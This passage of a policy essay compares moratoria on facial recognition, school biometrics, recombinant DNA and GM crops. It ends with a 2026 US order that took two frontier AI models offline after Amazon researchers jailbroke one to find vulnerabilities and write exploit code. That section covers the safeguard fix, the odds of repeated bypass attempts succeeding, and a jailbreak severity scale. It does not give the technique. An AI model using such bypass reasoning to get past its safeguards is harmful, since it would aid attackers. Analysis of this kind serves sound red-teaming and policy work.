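It is unclear how much the bans reduced police use of facial recognition. Defenders could fairly call a ban successful if it eliminated most use, even if some officers broke it, but low use after a ban does not show that the ban caused a reduction. San Francisco's police had stopped testing the software two years before their ban, so low use afterwards may show only that they never had much interest in it. In Austin, officers discovered Leander's Clearview account after the ban had begun, and the records do not show how many searches they would have run with an account of their own.

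Searches that escape a ban may also be more dangerous than the ones it prevents. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, warned customers in 2023 that sharing results with untrained people raises the chance of mistakes, though he also worried that sharing was bad for business. An Austin detective who received a row of faces by email had no city protocol for judging them, because city policy didn't allow anyone to look at them. Nobody has measured how evading a ban changes a search's risk of ending in a wrongful arrest, but if it triples that risk, a ban that stops 85% of searches prevents only 55% of wrongful arrests.

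Displacement also made it harder to learn anything, because officers who are breaking a rule have a strong incentive not to record how many matches were wrong. A department that searches openly can keep that record. San Francisco's five requests are known because the city requires its police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology.

### Why New Orleans repealed its ban

The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020) reports that New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials. The ban lasted 19 months. Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration wrote an ordinance to undo it, and the council passed a version on 21 July 2022, by four votes to two in most accounts.

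The main argument was crime. Homicide reports were 67% higher over two years than over the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022), and Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, said the department needed technology to solve the killings. The City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022) gives public safety as the reason for the ordinance and does not mention accuracy.

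Opponents said the software was worse at identifying Black people, and supporters answered that a match was no different from a witness picking someone out of a line-up, according to Audacy's *New Orleans City Council approves use of facial recognition tech for NOPD*. A coalition that included EPIC, a privacy group, argued that surveillance technologies of this kind had not been shown to affect crime. These arguments were already available in 2020. The council could have sought new evidence by asking the police how many of the unsolved killings had left a usable picture of an unknown suspect, which would have shown the maximum number the software could help solve.

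The council wanted judges to be its main safeguard, and a companion ordinance would have required a judge's approval for each search. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the criminal court's judges objected because nobody had explained to them how the technology worked or how police would use it. The ban had been in place for 19 months by then. The judges' administrator said they would need time to understand the technology thoroughly. The council removed the requirement and invited the judges to join a working group.

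That same ordinance required quarterly reports on police requests, including whether each led to an arrest. The repeal therefore produced more information about facial recognition in New Orleans than the ban had, even though the reports omitted Project NOLA. The reports also cast doubt on the case for repeal. By May 2025, official searches had led to one arrest in more than two and a half years. Violent crime in the city had fallen to a historic low by then, but the searches can have contributed little to that fall.

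### Virginia and California

Virginia approved a ban on local police use of facial recognition in 2021 and lifted it in July 2022. Reuters attributes the wider retreat from bans to rising crime and increased lobbying by the software's developers. Virginia's replacement law limits police to software that has scored at least 98% for accuracy in a NIST evaluation, with little variation between demographic groups. No other reversal came as close to having an exit condition. But NIST had been publishing such results since before the ban, so the legislature could have set the same threshold in 2021. The threshold also applies only to the software, and the wrongful arrests depended at least as much on the people who used its results.

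The repeal was only partial. Virginia still bars police from using facial recognition to identify or track people live, as do Maryland, Montana and Vermont, according to a trade group, the Security Industry Association, whose count the Post cited in May 2025.

California's limit was a moratorium in the strict sense. It barred facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from January 2020. Because it expired on a set date, at the start of 2023, nobody had to show that the technology had become safer, or even argue that crime made it necessary. The limit did not cover searches of photographs from other cameras, so the intelligence centre could lawfully run facial recognition on San Francisco's bulletin in 2020.

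San Francisco voters narrowed the city's ban in March 2024, when they approved a measure that, according to SFist, allows police to use drones equipped with facial recognition.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

There was no mass repeal of the bans, though some people expected one in 2022. That July, the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing on Use of* (2022) presented New Orleans as part of a trend. But in 2024 the association itself counted 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use. Its 2025 count, which covers only live use, lists four states and at least 19 cities.

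In New Orleans, the exposure of Project NOLA led to an attempt to legalise the arrangement. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes the proposed Ordinance 35,137, which would have authorised live facial recognition through the private network. Kirkpatrick argued for access to the alerts, citing the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street and a jailbreak in May 2025, after which Project NOLA had tracked one of the ten escapees. She again cited successes without giving a count of errors. An independent report on the attack, overseen by former New York police commissioner William Bratton, had suggested drones and several other new tools for the city's police but did not recommend facial recognition.

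Council member Oliver Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said it wanted "further study on impacts" and time to examine a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Concerns about immigration enforcement also stalled an alternative plan for a city-run camera network. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that no city ordinance could protect residents if state or federal authorities decided to take over such a system. A new concern about harm therefore affected the outcome, but it came from events in Washington and Baton Rouge rather than from research.

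The dispute over federal influence has continued under a new mayor, Helena Moreno, who helped sponsor the 2022 safeguards. On 31 August 2026 the city announced that it would not apply for a federal programme that pays for high-tech policing on conditions that include help with deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*).

Councils elsewhere have begun to impose similar stops on cameras that read licence plates. In September 2026, the council of Livingston Parish, Louisiana, voted unanimously to prevent the installation of new ones (WBRZ, *Livingston Parish Council unanimously votes to prevent installation of new Flock cameras*, 2026). New Bedford, Massachusetts, chose a temporary shutdown that month. Councillor Shane Burgo wanted "tangible" regulation within months rather than a permanent ban (Lennon, *City Council passes temporary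 ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, 2026).

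## Moratoria that had a study attached

Few of the facial recognition laws in American cities required a study, but New York State's law on schools did. In December 2020 the state stopped schools from using facial recognition and other biometric technology, ordered a study, and did not allow schools to resume before the results were in.

### New York's schools

The Lockport school district, in western New York, had spent $1.4 million on a system that compared the faces of people entering its buildings with a list of people the district wanted to keep out. Time reports that Lockport was among the first districts in the country to adopt such a system after a series of mass shootings at schools. State officials let the district start using it in January 2020 on certain conditions, including that no student be put on the list. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued the state's education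 department on behalf of two parents, and the district stopped using the system later that year. Foss (2023), in *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*, reports that the lawsuit became moot when the governor signed the moratorium.

*N.Y. State Technology Law Section 106-B*, as published by Public.Law, kept the moratorium in place until 1 July 2022 or until the education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorise it until the state's information technology office had published a report on twelve topics, including whether false matches were more common for some groups, whether the technology made schools safer, and what had happened in schools that already used it. The office also had to hold public hearings. The law set no deadline and provided no budget for this work, and the report came out in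 August 2023, 13 months after the earliest date the moratorium could have ended.

Student Privacy Compass' *New York Hits Pause on Biometric Technology in Schools* points out that the law covered every kind of biometric technology, so during the moratorium schools lost security cameras and also tools they used for lunch payments, attendance and some special education services. In late January 2021 the legislature had to amend the law so that schools could keep checking job candidates' fingerprints.

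The office worked from published research and consultation, and concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools "may outweigh the benefits". Its most telling evidence came from the Violence Project, a nonprofit, which reported that 70% of school shooters between 1980 and 2019 were current students. Lockport had to leave students off its list, so its cameras would not have flagged most such attackers. The moratorium did not produce this figure, but the study applied it to a decision that officials had already made once without it.

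On 27 September 2023 New York State's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned facial recognition in schools until further order. The order cites possibly higher rates of false matches for several groups, including children and people of colour, and a lack of information about real cases in which the technology had helped to prevent violence (New York State Education Department, 2023). It left schools to decide about other biometric tools. The study had found low risks and some benefits for fingerprints. For voice, gait and iris recognition, the order describes the concerns as "unknown", because schools hardly used them. Missing evidence therefore counted only against facial recognition. That is defensible, since facial recognition had known harms and unproven benefits, but it means that much of the decision depended on where the department placed the burden of proof.

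Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, told Foss that the report was incomplete and out of date, and that unequal error rates were "mostly a solved problem". But NIST's later tests still found large gaps between groups in some algorithms. His claim that the report was incomplete was better supported. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition shut out of New York State schools* called the report "equivocating", and Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* quotes the report's view that administrative uses of facial recognition, which the order also banned, probably carried lower risks, though each school would need to evaluate them.

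A small trial could have answered some of the twelve questions. If a district scans 4,000 faces a day and the system raises a false alarm once in 20,000 scans, there will be one false alarm per school week, or 36 in a 180-day school year. That is enough to show within a year or so how often guards stop the wrong person. No trial of that size could show whether the cameras prevent shootings, because shootings are too rare. The legislature had asked about both in the same law, but the question about shootings could only get an indirect answer, like the one about current students.

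By June 2026 the state Senate had passed a bill, LegiScan's *NY S09643* (2026), that would write into statute a ban on nearly all biometric technology in schools and delete the clauses about the study. NYCLU's *Biometrics in Schools Ban* supports the bill as a way to "codify and expand" the commissioner's rules. The bill would let students use a fingerprint to log in to a computer but not to pay for lunch, although the study had found benefits in both.

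### Recombinant DNA

New York's officials had research to read, but the biologists who called the best-known scientific moratorium, in 1974, were worried about something nobody had seen happen. They had just learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA that multiplies inside a bacterium. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to combine genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with DNA that could multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried tumour genes into people.

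In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. This was close to an exit condition, though Berg and his co-signers did not specify what evaluation would be good enough. They also asked NIH to set up a committee that would, among other things, oversee experiments on the hazards, and they called for an international meeting.

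About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that some experiments should still wait. They had very few measurements to base those estimates on. They were able to agree largely because of a safeguard promoted by the biologist Sydney Brenner, which was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built such a strain, but it took him much longer than people at the meeting had hoped. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that set levels of physical and biological containment for different experiments and prohibited the ones it considered most dangerous.

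The seven months between the letter and Asilomar produced mostly discussion and a plan for rules. Some evidence came in June 1975, when *Nature* published two British studies in which volunteers had swallowed K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. The bacteria usually disappeared from the volunteers' guts within days, which suggested that escaped K-12 would not establish itself easily. The studies did not require joining any DNA, so the moratorium did not prevent them. In 1977, a year after the guidelines, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and largely agreed that K-12 could not be turned into an epidemic germ by accident.

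The direct test came later still, with results published in *Science* in March 1979. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very readily and leaves traces that are easy to detect. Under maximum containment, they put its DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some injected preparations containing two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics cited those infections as proof that infection by this route was possible. The researchers interpreted the results as showing that putting a virus's genes into bacteria made them much less dangerous than the virus. Their interpretation fits the data better, but the experiment tested only one virus in one host.

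The letter had halted the kind of experiment that this test required. Its signatories could have exempted hazard tests in a high-containment laboratory, which might have produced an answer sooner. After 1976 the obstacle was that few laboratories met the new standard. NIH began to relax the guidelines in January 1979. By then it knew of the mouse results, and laboratories had worked for several years without a known accident of the feared kind. People working under restrictions after the moratorium therefore learned most of what changed the rules.

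The restrictions also moved some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the work needed maximum containment. The experiment moved to a safer laboratory, not to a less safe one as critics of moratoria usually fear.

In July 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier recombinant DNA work while a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, studied it. The board heard both sides for months and recommended letting the work proceed with precautions somewhat stricter than NIH's. It discovered nothing new about bacteria, but the council had said at the outset who would answer the question, and in February 1977 it adopted the board's recommendation.

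### Britain's farm-scale trials

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell British farmers maize, beet and oilseed rape that were genetically modified (GM) to survive a powerful weedkiller. A farmer could spray the whole field after the crop had come up and kill only the weeds. English Nature, the government's adviser on wildlife, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds worried about the insects and birds that depend on those weeds. Broadleaved weeds already had few chances to grow and set seed in cereal fields, and perhaps their last chance was in the crops that farmers plant between years of cereals, such as rape.

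According to FWi's *Government delays GM crops* (1999), ministers told their own MPs that a formal moratorium on commercial planting of GM crops would breach European law, but promised there would be no such planting until they were convinced it posed no risk to wildlife. They got a moratorium by agreement in November 1999, when SCIMAC, the industry's body, accepted that nobody would plant GM crops widely until a set of farm-scale trials was complete, and that the companies would seek no direct commercial benefit from the trial crops. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the trial crops also had to be destroyed at harvest.

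The researchers tested only whether growing these crops, with the weedkillers that went with them, would leave more or less wildlife in the field than ordinary farming did. Weeds vary widely from farm to farm with the soil, the weather and earlier farming. The researchers therefore split each field in two and sowed one half with the GM variety and the other with a conventional one, so that both halves had the same weather and much the same soil and history. Farmers managed each half as was usual or recommended for that crop.

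The two halves of a field would still differ by chance, and only repeating the comparison in more fields could reduce that error. If chance alone typically makes the weed counts in two halves differ by 80%, the error in the average difference is 16% with 25 fields (80 divided by the square root of 25) and 10% with 64. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, the ecologist Geoff Squire recalls that his team analysed older data and concluded that the experiment needed 60 to 75 fields per crop. The agreement with industry capped plantings at 20 to 25 fields per crop per year (Hansard 2000), or 60 to 75 over three years, so the experiment's needs determined the scale of planting.

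*Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later paper that reused the data, reports 266 fields across Great Britain, including 68 of maize. *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape* draws on 255 of the fields, including 58 of maize. Researchers sampled weeds and invertebrates at fixed points along lines running 32 metres into each half of a field, and used a suction device to collect insects from the soil and plants. The government paid £5.9 million over four years for the ecological work, and the companies paid for everything else (Hansard, 2003). The trial plantings covered about 1,560 hectares in total (Hansard, 2004).

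The results for the three spring-sown crops appeared in October 2003.

| Crop | Fields selected | Wildlife in the GM half, compared with the conventional half | Government's decision, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 68 | More | Approve in principle, with conditions |
| Beet | 66 | Less | Oppose |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Less | Oppose |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broadleaved weeds, bees and butterflies (published in 2005) | None yet |

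Squire attributes the difference between crops to when farmers sprayed them. On conventional beet and rape, farmers mostly used weedkiller near sowing, so weeds that came up afterwards survived beneath the crop and set seed. The GM crops let farmers spray later and kill those weeds too. On conventional maize, the weedkillers already in use, especially atrazine, were so effective that the GM system was gentler on weeds. The loss of weeds also reduced the numbers of insects that eat them and of those insects' predators.

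The trials gave ministers knowledge about risk that let them judge crops separately, when they might otherwise have approved or refused them together. The results also corrected the terms of the public argument. The harm came from the spraying, and the government's scientific advisers, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, stated that a crop bred by ordinary methods to resist the same weedkillers would be expected to have similar effects, in advice carried by SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004). The choice of crop mattered more than whether it was GM. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, told Parliament that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional. The trials provided no evidence about whether GM food was safe to eat, and they were not designed to measure the spread of genes to other plants.

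The maize result was the weakest because the study compared GM maize with maize treated with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was phasing out and that no farmer would be using within a few years. (Gryphon's study of viruses had a similar weakness when it compared altered flu with the 1918 strain.) In March 2004 a parliamentary committee called the comparison invalid and asked for the crop to be tested again before anyone planted it commercially, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). On the same day, Nature published a further analysis, which suggested that losing atrazine would reduce the advantage of GM maize but not remove it. The committee still had reason to want more data, because few of the trial fields had gone without atrazine and related weedkillers.

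Supporters of the technology had a different objection, that farmers could compensate by leaving strips unsprayed, or by using the GM crop in one year to avoid heavier spraying in another. The advisers accepted that other ways of managing the crops could have different effects. Squire doubted that farmers would do this voluntarily, since they had adopted earlier weedkillers without compensating for the damage. The trials could not settle how farmers would behave when they were not being monitored.

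On 9 March 2004, Beckett announced a decision that followed the evidence for each crop. According to Hansard (2004), Britain would oppose growing the beet and the rape anywhere in the European Union under the regime used in the trials. It would agree to the maize only if farmers grew it as in the trials or in another way that did no harm. The company would also have to monitor changes in weedkiller use and submit new evidence to renew its permit in 2006.

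But in January 2002, with a season of spring sowing still to come, the government had said that the trial results would not be enough to allow commercial growing and that it would also hold a public debate (Just Food's *Public debate on GM crops before commercialisation, says Beckett* (2002)). Participants in the debate were generally uneasy and showed little support for early planting, and a separate economic study found that existing GM crops offered British farmers only small benefits. Rules for keeping GM and other crops apart and a scheme to compensate neighbours were still to come. On 31 March 2004 Bayer, the company with the approved maize, gave up, so the maize went ungrown like the crops that had failed their trials. In a statement on SeedQuest, Bayer complained of "yet another 'open-ended' period of delay" that would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable. The government then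 thought it unlikely that anyone would grow GM crops in Britain for the foreseeable future, as the European Union's research news service CORDIS reported.

Even so, the British trials came closer than any other case here to combining a moratorium and a study. GM crops were still grown in Britain, but on a commercial scale only in a few hundred half-fields, under observation. The moratorium made the experiment possible in several ways. Companies paid most of the farming costs because the trials were their only route to the market. Wide planting could also have spoiled the comparison for oilseed rape, whose seed persists in soil for years and whose pollen travels for kilometres, because GM plants might have appeared in the conventional halves. And ministers could still reject the crops when the results came, because no farmer yet depended on them.

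The experiment also made the moratorium possible. Ministers believed they could not impose one, so they needed to offer the industry something in return for waiting, and a trial of known length was a reasonable offer. The trial also gave them an answer to campaigners who wanted every GM plant removed from the fields. The discovery of impurities in a shipment of trial seed prompted loud calls to abandon the programme. Protesters wrecked some sites, but according to Squire the study lost very little data as a result.

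North America offers a rough comparison. Farmers there had been growing weedkiller-resistant crops commercially for years, with no moratorium, but Squire writes that when the British trials began, nobody in such countries had studied the ecological effects on a large scale. Those countries might have learned some of this eventually, but Britain knew it before making its decision.

### Switzerland

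Swiss voters went further than the British ministers and in November 2005 approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially, with 55.7% in favour and a majority in every canton. Research plantings remained legal. A few days later the government commissioned a 12-million-franc national research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants, which ran about 30 projects between 2007 and 2011.

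The moratorium allowed outdoor research, and the largest field experiments tested wheat with an added gene for resistance to mildew, a fungal disease. In the greenhouse, the modified plants did better than ordinary ones without fungicide. In the field they still resisted mildew, but some lines yielded less than the unmodified wheat, by as much as 56% in one case, and caught more of another fungal disease, ergot. Greenhouse studies alone would have missed these problems. The field trials were expensive, partly because masked protesters had attacked one site in June 2008. For every franc the researchers spent on the science, they and the authorities spent about another 78 centimes on security.

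In 2010 parliament extended the moratorium to November 2013, and the unfinished research was a main reason. The programme's final report came out in August 2012. It found no evidence that the GM plants studied harmed the environment in ways that conventional crops did not, and its review of other research found no harm to health. It concluded that Swiss farmers could grow GM and other crops near each other at a tolerable cost, but that the GM crops then on sale would bring them little economic benefit.

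A few months later parliament extended the moratorium again, to the end of 2017. It has done so three more times since, most recently in 2025, to the end of 2030. These extensions are hard to justify if the moratorium was meant to last until scientists had checked for harm, but its defenders had other reasons. Many Swiss consumers did not want GM food, farmers saw a commercial advantage in selling GM-free produce, and small farms close together made it difficult to keep GM and other crops separate. No finding about soil or insects could have addressed these reasons, and the programme's finding that the benefits would be small made it easy for politicians to keep extending the moratorium.

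The voters had set an end date for the moratorium but no condition for lifting it, so parliament could renew it whatever the research found. The government drafted rules for letting GM and conventional crops coexist, but parliament declined to adopt them. Newer methods that can edit a plant's own genes without adding DNA from another species have since reopened the debate. In April 2025 the government published a draft law that would regulate some of these plants separately, and the extension to 2030 gives parliament time to decide on it. The older kind of GM crop, which the 12 million francs was spent studying, stays under the moratorium.

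## The 2026 order that took two frontier AI models offline for 18 days

In June 2026, a US government order took two AI models offline for 18 days, whereas Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops has lasted two decades. No study accompanied the US order. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

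### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

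Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable when they found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they urged him to tell the treasury secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

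A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived early that evening. According to News Times (2026), the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model "until further notice", and the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, leaving its other models available.

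### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a fuller explanation the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that Fable's guardrails separated a consumer product from the hacking abilities of Mythos, so a way past them was hard to dismiss as minor. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that it had never refused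 a fix and had received no details.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding minor and the response disproportionate. It said the flaws in the demonstration were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

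Anthropic and Sacks were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was judging what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while Sacks was worried about what someone else might obtain with the same technique. The demonstration involved only minor flaws, so it would take further tests to establish what else the technique could do. Anthropic later reported that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

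The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan write that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic months earlier over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. If these other concerns played a part, testing the jailbreak could not have resolved them.

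### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved. Fable stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because a list of approved users can limit access to a restricted model but not to one sold to the public.

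Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter mentioned Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that he gave no criteria for doing so.

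The order had no exit condition either. The closest thing to one came a day later, when Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. It was unclear what would count as a patch. Blocking the reported technique was feasible, but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the order and what technical evaluations supported it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

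Anthropic eventually offered both a repair and promises about its future conduct. It is hard to tell which mattered more without the government's reasoning.

### What people learned, and what they repaired

| Result | Kind | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of Fable with other models | Risk knowledge | The conclusion and the names of the models |
| New safeguard | Repair | The share of attempts it blocks |
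| Severity scale for jailbreaks | Proposed common standard | An early draft with examples |
| Programme for outside researchers | A way to learn later | An invitation to take part |
| Government analysis | Risk knowledge, if it contained new findings | The verdict |

The comparison is the clearest case of risk knowledge. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, keeping Fable offline prevents little harm of this kind. But Anthropic had already reached much the same conclusion by the evening of 12 June, and it could have tested other companies' models without switching off its own. It also had much to gain from this result, which is a reason to want the government's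 figures too.

The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Cybersecurity Dive also noted this drawback for defenders.

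How much this repair was worth depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If the technique only allowed routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, blocking it prevented little harm and inconvenienced some programmers. If it could have led to something worse, blocking 99% of attempts was valuable but not sufficient. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account. (Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.)

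The order probably sped up the repair, since a company that considered the finding minor would otherwise have had less reason to hurry. But training the classifier did not require taking the model offline, so the shutdown itself could only protect people from misuse until the classifier was ready.

The government's own analysis could have been the most useful result, because officials were not selling the model. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict does not show how much the repair helped, and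 if the original safeguards were already that strong, the case for the order is weaker. Officials had good reason to keep the technique secret, but they could have published how they tested the safeguards and how often they got past them without giving attackers much help.

### A scale for the next dispute

Officials and Anthropic had argued about the jailbreak's severity without a common way to measure it. In early July, after Fable had returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale grades a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker must still do, and how easy it is to discover.

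This standard is mainly an agreement about how to judge findings rather than a finding itself. It may still be the most lasting result of the episode, because it could let officials respond differently to minor and grave jailbreaks. It is also fairly directly linked to the order, since Anthropic said the events had made clear the need for such a standard.

The draft has a weakness that bears on the June dispute. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it gets a 0 and the scoring stops. Amazon's finding would get a 0 if Anthropic's account of it is right. Assessors would then not score how many other attacks the same technique might help with, which was close to Sacks's concern. They may, however, raise a grade at their discretion.

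The comparison with existing tools also changes over time. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. A lower score is reasonable when defenders have had time to fix their systems. It is less reassuring if the only reason is that more AI models can now help attackers.

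The programme invites outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable. It may produce more knowledge than the shutdown did, but it could not start properly until researchers regained access to the model.

### Where the users went

Users who lost Fable could switch to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. They could also try GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai began rolling out the day after the order, with its weights (the trained model's numbers) free to download. Chen and Soni reported for Reuters that some experts thought the restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2.

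For ordinary work, these were weaker substitutes. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 1,587 for Fable, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2 on a test of business documents. If the test uses the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable's work to Opus's about 79% of the time and to GLM's about 86% of the time. The test does not measure hacking ability. For the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, Anthropic's own comparison suggests that the substitutes were just as good.

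The best figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares each company's share of the text that users sent to models through the service.

| Company | Week before launch (2–8 June) | Launch week (9–15 June) | Last full week offline (23–29 June) | Change, first to last, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
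| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

The post concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost after its peak, but the peak week included Fable's launch. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share was down by only 1.5 points, and its volume was up by more than a fifth because total traffic had grown by a third. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, lost 6.8 points over the same period, enough to account for all of GLM's gain. The zeros for GLM are also doubtful, since the post's daily figures imply that an older GLM model already had nearly 2% of the traffic.

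Some developers probably moved from Claude to GLM, but the figures don't show that many did. GLM-5.2 was cheap and new, and would have attracted users that week even without the order. OpenRouter's customers can also switch more easily than most, because they can change models without changing supplier. Most of Fable's users had had access to it for only three days, so they are unlikely to have come to depend on it. Even in July, after Fable returned, businesses spent less on it than on either Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, according to billing data cited by the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks its price put customers off.

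Displacement of harmful use matters more than lost sales, and nobody has measured it. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, an attacker could have got the same help from another model, and the order prevented almost nothing. If the government was right, no other public model had the capabilities the jailbreak exposed, and the order may have prevented real harm. Either way, organisations that had used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks.

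The order restricted access to two finished models but did not bar Anthropic from training others. It may have slowed the company's research a little, since foreign employees could not use the new models until 26 June and senior technical staff were busy in Washington. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5, on 24 July, so its developers were almost certainly working on it while Fable was offline.

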